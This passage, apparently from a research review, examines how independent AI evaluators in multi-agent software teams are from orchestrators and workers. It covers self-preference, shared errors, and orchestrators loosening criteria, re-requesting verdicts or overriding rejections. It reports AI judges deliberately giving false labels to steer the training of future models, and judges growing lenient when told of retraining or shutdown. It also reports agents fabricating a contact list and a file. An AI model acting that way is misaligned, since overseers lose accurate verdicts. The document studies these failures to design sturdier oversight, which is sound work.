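| Single agent | Nobody else | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | The other agents | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator that divided the task | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator, with some exchange between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The error-amplification column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work a team's coordination failures create. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The difference in failed tasks is far smaller, with Kim and colleagues putting a team's failure rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The average success rates in the table imply about 1.2 times for independent teams and almost no difference for centralised ones. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification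 did not significantly predict whether a team succeeded.

The orchestrator's check still appears to catch some faults. Centralised teams left out facts they needed in 8% of cases, compared with 24% for independent teams and 16% to 25% for single agents. An assigner may be well placed to notice such omissions because it has seen the whole task. But the arrangements also differ in how agents share information, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

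In the centralised teams, the orchestrator both assigns the work and evaluates it. These teams did better than independent teams, which shows that a check by the assigner can be better than no check. The study did not test a team in which one agent divides the task and another judges the results. Decentralised teams come closest to having evaluators that play no part in assigning the work, and they succeeded about as often as centralised teams, but they had no assigner.

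Centralised teams did best on financial analysis, where they succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. This work divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. On planning tasks from the video game Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded only 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. The centralised team's orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

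Checking each agent's output would miss this bad assignment. The agents might look up the recipe and count the materials perfectly, and an orchestrator that judged only their results would accept them. An evaluator would have to ask whether the subtasks should exist, which is harder to expect from the agent that created them.

The study also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, which resembles the pattern in TeamBench. Because they had only six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues treat the statistical relationship between single-agent performance and the effect of extra agents as a tendency, not a confirmed result.

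### Moving the accountable agent

Making an agent answerable for the result might improve its judgement. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea using RACI, a management scheme that labels each team member as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. It compared three versions of a team with the same roles and models, which differed only in whether the Chair, the Critic or nobody had the "accountable" label.

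They then varied how the team produced its answer. When the agents voted or debated, the software never used the label, so any difference between the three versions had to be noise. The versions' average scores on mathematics problems over three repeats differed by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a single repeat the gap was about 0.17, so one run of ten questions is weak evidence of a difference between versions.

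The label did matter in a method called LLM-Blender, where the accountable agent writes the final answer by combining the others' drafts. On questions that require facts from several documents, moving the label from the Chair to the Critic raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.42, and the Critic's version scored higher in all three repeats. The Chair and the Critic ran on different models, so the move also changed which model wrote the answer. In a similar method where the Chair wrote the final answer whichever agent had the label, the ranking of the three versions changed from one repeat to the next.

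When Chen and colleagues tried other models, the better place for the label changed. They tested only ten questions at a time, so even the consistent result is tentative. But the mechanism is clear enough to be useful for the invoice team. Calling the orchestrator or the evaluator "accountable" will probably do little unless the harness also gives it a power, such as blocking a release. The accountable agent wrote answers and did not judge other agents' work, so the experiment did not directly test for biased verdicts.

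### Teams without an assigner

A team can also keep the assigner from judging by not having an assigner. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared several ways of organising agents on invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In the centralised version, one agent assigned roles to the others, which then worked in parallel. In the "sequential" version, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read the earlier agents' output, then chose its own role or opted not to take part.

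With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sequential teams scored 0.875 for quality and centralised teams scored 0.767. Sequential teams also scored higher, by about 12%, with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. In a pilot with eight agents, teams whose members had complete freedom and all chose their roles at the same time did worst, scoring 0.503, compared with 0.640 for centralised teams and 0.724 for sequential ones.

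The result counts against the assumption that a team needs a manager to hand out roles. It doesn't show that the coordinator's assignments were the problem, because the sequential agents could also read one another's finished work, while agents under the coordinator couldn't see what the others were producing. Dochkina gives this as the reason for the sequential teams' success. A fairer test would have a coordinator assign the roles and then have the agents work in order, each reading the work of those before it.

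An AI model outside the team scored all the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina warns that such judges may prefer longer answers, and the study has no human ratings to check the scores against. Neither kind of team included an evaluator that could reject work. An agent that picks its own role both assigns the work and does it, so a team of such agents would still need someone else to evaluate the results.

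### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives the same finished work to the agent that assigned it and to an agent that did not. TeamBench could be extended to do this by letting the Planner read the finished work and the test logs and write the verdict. Comparing pass rates would not be enough, because the Planner's objections would change the work. Researchers should instead freeze each submission before anyone judges it, then collect separate verdicts from three judges that run on the same model:

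- the Planner, with its own instructions to the Executor still in its context;
- an informed newcomer, which reads the requirements and the same instructions but learns that another agent wrote them;
- an uninformed newcomer, which reads only the requirements.

All three would also see the work and the logs. If the Planner accepted more failing work than the informed newcomer, the likely cause would be its role in assigning the work, since both had read the same instructions. A difference between the two newcomers would show the effect of reading the instructions. TeamBench's current Verifier is closest to the informed newcomer, because it can read the messages between the other agents.

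The researchers should also record why each submission failed, for example because the Planner left out a requirement or because the Executor ignored one that the Planner passed on. In a sample of 792 TeamBench runs, about a fifth of the key terms in the requirements never appeared in the Planner's messages, so there should be enough omissions to study. If the Planner is lenient because it is reviewing its own work, it should be especially lenient towards failures caused by its own omissions. If it is equally lenient towards the Executor's mistakes, it may be lenient in general.

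If the informed newcomer accepts 50% of failing work and the Planner accepts 60%, researchers would need about 385 failing submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, treating the two judges' verdicts as independent. A test of this size should be feasible, since the experiment with mixed models produced 778 failing submissions that had a verdict. The judges should also assess sound work, because the Planner's knowledge of the task might help it avoid rejecting good work that a newcomer misunderstands.

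## How independent is a separate AI evaluator?

The invoice team's harness can check that the orchestrator, the worker and the evaluator have different names. It can't check whether they would overlook the same things, as copies of one model probably would. Even an evaluator on a different model may base its verdict on the worker's own report. TeamBench's Verifiers had neither planned nor done the work, yet they accepted about half of the failing work they judged.

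### Preference for its own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied models that judged summaries of news articles, and found a correlation between a model's ability to recognise its own summaries and its preference for them. But a good model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, and summaries have no answer key against which to check this.

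*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and short programs, because their answers can be checked. Each of 11 judge models compared its own answer with those of seven other models. The judge was not told which model wrote each answer, and it saw every pair in both orders because the order can affect the verdict.

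When a strong model preferred its own answer, it was usually right. In pairs of mathematics answers where exactly one was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

Both results can hold because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs and it always prefers those answers, but it also prefers its own answer in 86% of the four pairs where it is wrong. It then prefers its own answer about 99 times and is right to do so 96 times. This error is small when ranking models, but an evaluator in an agent team is there to catch the four wrong answers.

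Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubted that such figures are evidence of judges preferring their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote the bad one. To test this, they took questions on which the judge had given the worse of two answers, replaced its answer with another model's that was also worse than the rival answer, and asked the judge again. The judge had written neither answer, so self-preference couldn't explain any remaining votes for the worse one.

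The table shows the average probability that a judge voted for the worse answer on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A panel of three other models decided which answer was worse. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge | Worse answer was its own | Worse answer was another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
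| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

Most of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of judging, though Gemma clearly favours its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but in the abstract they use the same figure for a different quantity, so the individual results are a safer guide.

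If the invoice team runs agent A and the evaluator on the same model, the evaluator will probably be weakest on the tasks that A gets wrong, whether because it favours A's code or because it finds the same things hard. The remedy depends on the cause, since disguising the author can't help a judge that doesn't understand the problem. These experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers, whereas the team's evaluator accepts or rejects a single piece of code, so 86% is not an estimate of its false-acceptance rate. The experiments also don't show whether an orchestrator favours its own plans, because they compare answers, code and summaries.

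### Hiding who did the work

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer graduate-level science questions and vote for the best answer. The answers carried anonymous labels in one setting and the models' names in another. With names, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. Its answer won 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. All 46 ties involved at least one model that had voted for itself.

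GPT-5 answered 84.8% of these questions correctly working alone, so it was probably justified in much of its self-voting. The increase is harder to justify, because a model's name is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is correct.

An experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) isolates the effect of a label by having judges compare two summaries written by the same language model. The judges compared them first without labels, then with one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of a traditional machine-learning system. Adding the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the probability, depending on the judge, towards the verdict that the labels favoured.

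Hiding names is therefore worth doing and adds almost no overhead to the harness, but it removes only part of the problem. GPT-5 voted for itself 81% of the time under anonymous labels, and the judges that preferred their own wrong mathematics did not see names either.

### Errors in common

Suppose agent A and the evaluator each miss 20% of a large set of possible faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the evaluator misses exactly the faults that A misses, 20% get through, the same as with no evaluator.

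Real pairs of models usually fall somewhere in between. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Then

*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

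For agent A and the evaluator, *c*<sub>exp</sub> = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of the faults, both catching or both missing each one, then *k* = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

| *k* | Faults that both miss | Share of A's missed faults that the evaluator also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Tested on its own, the evaluator would miss 20% of faults in every row. But it matters only for the faults that A has left in the code, and at *k* = 0.5 it misses 60% of those. A weaker evaluator can therefore be the better choice. One that misses 40% of all faults, but independently of A, would let 8% through instead of 12%.

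Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models give to each option. They then used it to test whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its errors matched the judge's.

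One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher.

Across all the models, similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge can produce this result without recognising or favouring a related model, because if both hold the same mistaken belief, the judge will mark the other model's mistake as correct.

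An evaluator from a different supplier may still make the same errors as the agent it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Goel and colleagues observe the same trend, which suggests the problem could grow as models improve.

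These studies mostly use multiple-choice questions, where agreement is easier to reach than in free-form work such as code. Faulty questions can also inflate agreement, because two good models will both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this as one possible explanation for its small result, in which GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tested were all marked wrong on the same six of 46 science questions.

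Adding more evaluators and taking a majority vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This suggests that the invoice team should look more closely at a lone objection instead of letting the majority overrule it, though the team would then spend more time on false alarms.

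### Knowing what the verdict is for

An evaluator that played no part in assigning a task has no earlier decision to defend. But it can still have a reason to prefer one verdict if its instructions describe what will happen afterwards.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The models had to judge whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant" even if Sonnet had a good reason to refuse.

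The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed the stated use of the labels. When told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train future models not to behave this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The rate fell to 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no such use, and to 16.7% when the training would instead discourage the behaviour in "compliant" transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same reversal cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then argued that the correct label would do harm.

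Judges from other companies erred far less often under the first prompt, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. However, the researchers had chosen refusals that involved issues Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They didn't search as hard for cases that might sway the other models, so the gap doesn't show that those models are safer judges in general.

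A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its calls then produced no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. In a separate test with the original definition, the researchers added an option to decline. The Claude judges chose it in most of their answers, but 4.4% to 26.7% of the labels were still wrong, depending on the model. An evaluator that declines openly is much less dangerous than one that gives a false verdict, because the harness can pass a declined case to a person.

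The same thing happened when an agent carried out a whole audit before labelling the result. When the prompt gave the first description of how the labels would be used, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the described use was reversed, the models mislabelled none of the 30 audits.

The stakes in those transcripts were unusually moral. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested plainer consequences. Three older judge models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, marked 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added that low scores would get the answering model retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

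The effect was clearest on borderline harmful answers. In one set, the judges flagged 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points fewer answers as unsafe whenever the prompt mentioned a consequence. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when the prompt told a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that high scores would lead to release, which should have made it stricter. Results on openly harmful answers were mixed, and the judges were stricter in two of the nine comparisons on the same benchmark.

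Of the 72 comparisons, 58 showed leniency or no change. Gupta and colleagues treat this as strong statistical evidence, but their test counts "no change" as leniency, even where a judge had flagged nothing to begin with. The effect on borderline answers is more convincing than the overall count.

They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments, though a keyword search could miss unusual phrasing. A developer who reads an evaluator's reasoning may find an open argument about consequences, as with the Claude judges, or no sign of them even when they influenced the judgment. Keeping information about consequences out of the prompt is more reliable than looking for its effects afterwards. The prompt for the invoice team's evaluator doesn't need to mention that a rejection would delay the launch or that the company is thinking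 of replacing agent A.

### Relying on other agents' reports

An evaluator can also lose its independence by taking its conclusions from the reports it reads. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, built the benchmark RI-Bench to test this. It gives a senior agent reports the researchers prepared in advance, changes one feature of them, and checks how this affects the agent's decision. Eight models each played the senior role in three settings based on real public records.

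| Setting | What the researchers planted | Failure they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review at a machine-learning conference | Three vague reviews against the paper's real outcome and one detailed review in favour of it | The final decision follows the three | 20% to 71%, depending on the model |
| A case before the US Supreme Court | One false fact about the case's history in a lawyer's argument | The ruling states it as true | 2.9% of all rulings |
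| A UK parliamentary inquiry | Two limitations on each of two witnesses' claims | The report cites a claim without either limitation | 20% to 65%, depending on the model |

The ranges come from runs in which the agents knew only their role and task. Claude Opus 5 did best in both, at 20%. GLM-5.3 followed the vague reviews most often, although it ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index.

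A model that follows the three reviews may still be right, because the conference's real decision may have been wrong. So Xie and colleagues also showed the models the papers without any reviews. On average, the models disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time without reviews and 48% of the time with three vague reviews opposing that decision. The reviews therefore increased disagreement by about 17 percentage points. They made no difference on average for Claude Opus 5 and a difference of 47 points for GLM-5.3.

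Removing the numerical scores from the reviews hardly changed this, so the models were responding to the text. The number of reviews on each side also mattered. In a smaller test with four models, the senior agent followed the vague side 28% of the time when that side had two reviews against one, and 62% of the time when it had four against one.

The court result is much better, probably in part because the judge could check the false fact against a correct record. Xie and colleagues point out that some models may instead have remembered the case. The true rate could be lower than 2.9%, because human readers confirmed only five of 15 sampled rulings that the automatic scoring had counted as failures. The parliamentary figures are less certain, because three people labelled the same sample of reports and their estimates of how often claims lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%.

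The researchers then listed the role's duties in the prompt. For instance, they told the chairs in the peer-review setting to weigh evidence rather than count votes. On average, the chairs then followed the vague reviews 28% of the time, down from 48%. In the parliamentary setting, the average rate of dropped limitations fell from 47% to 33%, though Claude Opus 5 stayed at 20% and Qwen3.5 went from 60% to 61%. Judges adopted the false fact about as rarely as before, but they explicitly corrected it in 25% of rulings, up from 9%.

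These instructions also reduced the chairs' agreement with majorities whose reviews were detailed and supported the real decision, from 99% to 91%. The duties seem to have made the agents more sceptical of majorities in general, including some they should have followed.

The peer-review setting had a second level of checking. An area chair read the paper and its reviews and made a recommendation. A program chair then read the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision. The final decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the program chair was instructed to override recommendations based only on a vote count, the two matched in 891 of 939 cases.

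In most of these cases the second level added almost nothing. The program chair may have matched the recommendation out of deference, but the results list a single model for each pair of chairs, and the same model reading the same material would often reach the same conclusion anyway. Running the program chair without the recommendation would show how much of the agreement comes from deference. RI-Bench also has no comparison in which the same reports come from outside a hierarchy, so it can't show whether the senior role causes any of these failures.

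Evaluators can influence one another in a similar way. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the answer that got the first vote won on 54.1% of questions when the models couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% when they could. If the invoice team uses several evaluators for one task, the harness should collect all the verdicts before showing any.

### Fresh contexts, other models and fixed tests

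Some 2026 products give their evaluator a fresh context, so it has less to defer to, but the underlying model stays the same. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested on mathematics saw only the question and two unattributed answers, and they still preferred their own mistakes. None of these experiments compares a fresh context with one that still contains the assignment, so they don't show how much a fresh context helps.

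Asking the evaluator to reason at length before giving its verdict has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for question difficulty. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, prompting the judge to reason step by step made labels more influential, shifting up to 71% of the probability. Longer reasoning may help when the judge uses it to work out the right answer, but may do harm when the judge mainly uses it to justify what a label suggests.

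The evidence for using a different model is stronger, since judges are more generous to models whose errors resemble their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites work in which judges marking against a rubric favoured models from their own family. But whether two models share a supplier is only a rough guide to how much their errors overlap. The invoice team could measure the overlap directly by planting known faults in finished code, such as a total in the wrong currency or a link to another customer's invoice. It would first record which faults agent A's model overlooks, then choose the evaluator that catches the most of them.

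A test written in ordinary code gives the same result whoever wrote the invoice software, whatever the worker claims and whatever happens after the verdict. Three of the influences described above therefore don't affect it, but shared errors still can. If agent A's model also writes the test, both the code and the test may assume that every customer pays in dollars. The experiments here use answer keys and automated tests to mark the judges, but they don't compare teams with and without such tests. The nearest evidence is the low rate of adopted errors in RI-Bench's court cases, where the false statement contradicted a written record. This gives the criteria writer some reason to phrase criteria as facts that a script or an evaluator can look up, such as "the currency on the invoice matches the currency in the payment record".

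## How can the assigner still influence the verdict?

Suppose the invoice team has an honest evaluator that runs on a different model from agent A and shares few of its errors. The orchestrator may still have other powers over the task that let it change the verdict or make it irrelevant. It could use them without intending to deceive anyone. If it has been told to finish tonight, loosening a criterion or getting a second opinion may be the quickest way to do so.

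### Loosening the criteria

An evaluator that applies the criteria faithfully also reproduces any flaws in them. If the orchestrator writes "every invoice shows a total", an invoice in the wrong currency passes. The orchestrator can also loosen a criterion after a rejection. If the evaluator rejects agent A's code because some totals differ from the database by a cent, the orchestrator can change "equals the total in the database" to "is within 1% of it", and the same code passes. The new wording also allows an error of €500 on a €50,000 invoice.

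The invoice team's locked criteria prevent both problems. But the orchestrator still decides which criteria each task must meet, and the harness can't check whether a criterion is attached to the right task. If the orchestrator attaches the currency criterion to agent B's web page, nobody applies it to A's code, which is where the fault would be.

A final check of the whole feature against the company's request would probably catch this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which is guidance for the Australian government, recommends such a check because every agent can do its own piece correctly and the result can still fail to meet the user's request. It cites Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction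 of earlier errors.

A final check comes late, when other work may already depend on the faulty part. Locking the criteria also makes it harder to correct one that is wrong. The company then needs someone other than the orchestrator who can change it, and the harness should cancel any acceptance that relied on the old wording.

### Briefing the evaluator

The orchestrator can also influence the verdict through what it tells the evaluator. It might write, accurately, that agent A tested the download with 40 sample customers and that every total was correct. If the summary doesn't mention that all 40 pay in dollars, the evaluator may not realise that the test covered no other currency.

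An orchestrator that writes the evaluator's prompt could shift verdicts by accident, because wording can affect an AI judge's decisions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeatedly compare pairs of answers. In a small test on ten questions, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that the way a prompt presents software work also affects AI judges. Adding an explicit reasoning structure made a GPT judge more accurate when judging code writing and repair, while several other additions made it much less accurate when judging software tests.

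The harness can avoid this by building the prompt from a fixed template, the original request and the work. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system for writing documents that restricts each reviewer's information in this way. One reviewer gets the draft and the source materials and checks whether the sources support the draft's claims. Another gets the draft and the assignment but cannot retrieve the sources, so it concentrates on whether the argument is coherent.

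Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text between agents with forms with fixed fields. In their example, a chatbot asks another agent to book a contractor's flight. If the request is in plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form would show it that the departure airport is blank, so it would ask. A form for the invoice team could have a field for "currencies tested", but whoever designs the form has to think of that field, and probably won't if they have forgotten about euros.

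The evaluator should also know where its evidence came from. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. If the harness labels each file with its creator, an evaluator can distinguish a test log from a file that agent A wrote to look like one, although the label doesn't show whether the log is complete.

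### Choosing the evaluator or asking again

One of TeamBench's Verifier models accepted more than twice as much failing work as another, so an orchestrator that picks the evaluator can strongly influence whether faulty code is accepted. The harness can remove this choice by selecting the evaluator at random, but the orchestrator may still be able to request another evaluation after a rejection.

Suppose it submits the same faulty code up to three times and stops at the first acceptance. If the verdicts are independent and the false-acceptance rate is *f*, the chance of at least one acceptance is

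1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>3</sup>

At the 49.4% acceptance rate that Kim and colleagues measured in TeamBench, the chance of at least one acceptance in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.506<sup>3</sup>, or 87%. If missing verdicts count as rejections, the rate is 22.3% and the chance is 1 − 0.777<sup>3</sup>, or 53%.

Nearly all sound work would also pass within three tries, so an acceptance would be very weak evidence that the work was sound. In TeamBench, a single acceptance raised the chance that work was sound from 28% to 43%, but an acceptance within three tries would raise it only to 31%.

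However, repeated verdicts are not independent, because a fault that is hard to see the first time is usually hard to see again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models this by giving each piece of work its own chance of acceptance, which stays the same for every verdict. The table applies that model to three verdicts on the same faulty work.

| How closely the verdicts are related | At least one accepts (*f* = 49.4%) | All three accept (*f* = 49.4%) | At least one accepts (*f* = 22.3%) | All three accept (*f* = 22.3%) |
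|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | 12% | 53% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 36% | 10% |
| Always the same | 49% | 49% | 22% | 22% |

The middle row assumes that the chance of acceptance follows a beta distribution, as in Iyengar's experiments. Correlation between evaluators makes it less useful for an orchestrator to keep asking. It also makes a company's requirement of three acceptances less useful, because the second and third evaluators add less information.

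Iyengar's data show strong correlation between judges on some questions. Eight AI judges marked answers to a set of mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on graduate-level science questions, a majority of nine accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge. The value of extra evaluators therefore depends on the kind of work, and a company would have to measure it on its own tasks.

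Yagubyan's results suggest that asking again works mainly in close cases. When a judge compared the same two answers 50 times, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts went against its majority, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About three questions in ten got the same verdict every time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, so verdicts on obviously faulty code may be steadier. But in *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most reliable judge on one benchmark gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

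Part of this variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of 11 models that marked essays, attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs to temperature, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, an orchestrator would gain less by asking again. But in the study, temperature hardly changed how severe each judge was, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always preferred the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent.

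A more direct remedy is for the harness to attach each verdict to an exact version of the code and refuse to send that version for evaluation again, except for one appeal. If an evaluation times out without a verdict, the harness should allow another request. The orchestrator could get round the rule by having agent A rename a variable and submit a "new" version. To prevent this, the harness should rerun the test that exposed the fault and send the code to a fresh evaluator only if it passes. This works less well for faults that no script can test, such as a confusing page.

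Genuinely new versions raise a different problem, because the number of attempts no longer matters in the same way. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), if each attempt is equally likely to be sound and the team stops at the first acceptance, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

*q* = *b* / *s*

where *b* is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, and *s* is the chance that an attempt is accepted at all. With the TeamBench counts, *b* is 384/1,083 and *s* is 669/1,083, so *q* is 57%, whether the team allows two attempts or twenty. In practice the figure may get worse with more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false acceptances of programs rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were finished early and the harder ones left over were more prone to them. This is a reason to bring in a person after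 a few rejections, as the invoice team does after three.

### Choosing who gets the easy tasks

An orchestrator can make one agent look better than another by giving it easier tasks, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose agents A and B are equally good, and each passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If the orchestrator gives A 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and gives B 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, then on average A will pass 82 tasks and B will pass 58.

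| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |

The orchestrator may have given A the easy work by accident, or because it expected less of A. Either way, anyone who looks only at the last column will conclude that A is much better and that the orchestrator was right to rely on it.

One remedy is to assign tasks at random, so that neither agent gets more than its share of easy ones except by luck. But if the harness split these 200 tasks evenly and at random, the two agents' scores would still differ by more than 6.5 percentage points about a third of the time. Random assignment also ignores any information the orchestrator has about which agents are good at which tasks. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) found, in a simulation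 of online piecework, that giving tasks to the workers known to be most reliable produced much better results than spreading them evenly. A compromise is to assign a fraction of the tasks at random and use only those to compare agents.

The other remedy is to adjust for difficulty. The company works out each agent's pass rate on easy and hard tasks separately, then averages the two using the same weights for both agents. With equal weights, A and B each score (90 + 50)/2 = 70%. But someone has to decide which tasks are hard. If the orchestrator does this, it can restore A's advantage by labelling A's easy tasks as hard.

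Task difficulty is also hard to predict. Model routers send each request to one of several AI models, often to save money by sending easy requests to cheaper models. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) lists "difficulty blindness" among four common failings of commercial routers and concludes that there is no reliable way to choose the right model for each request. Giving the same task to several agents would measure its difficulty better, but would cost several times as much.

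Evaluators can make the comparison worse by judging easy and hard work differently. Iyengar reports that an AI verifier of software repairs was more lenient on easy problems. An agent assigned mostly easy tasks would then benefit from both the tasks and the leniency.

### Overriding the verdict

If the orchestrator controls releases, it can release rejected code as a "known issue". It can also close the rejected task and open a new one with no history. In the invoice team, a script releases only accepted versions, which prevents the first workaround.

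That script has to look up the verdict itself. Suppose another agent releases the code, and the orchestrator tells it that the evaluator has approved agent A's work. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as authorised. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for cases where a party without permission for an action gets one that has permission to carry it out. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive step, so the releasing agent would need to read the verdict log before acting.

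Making every rejection final means losing good work that evaluators wrongly reject. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. TeamBench's Verifiers rarely rejected sound work, so the problem varies a lot between settings. In data that Iyengar analysed, an agent working alone fixed 32.5% of a set of software problems at the first attempt. That share fell to 25.1% when an AI verifier filtered out repairs it judged unlikely to work, because the agent had no second attempt to replace the good repairs the verifier rejected.

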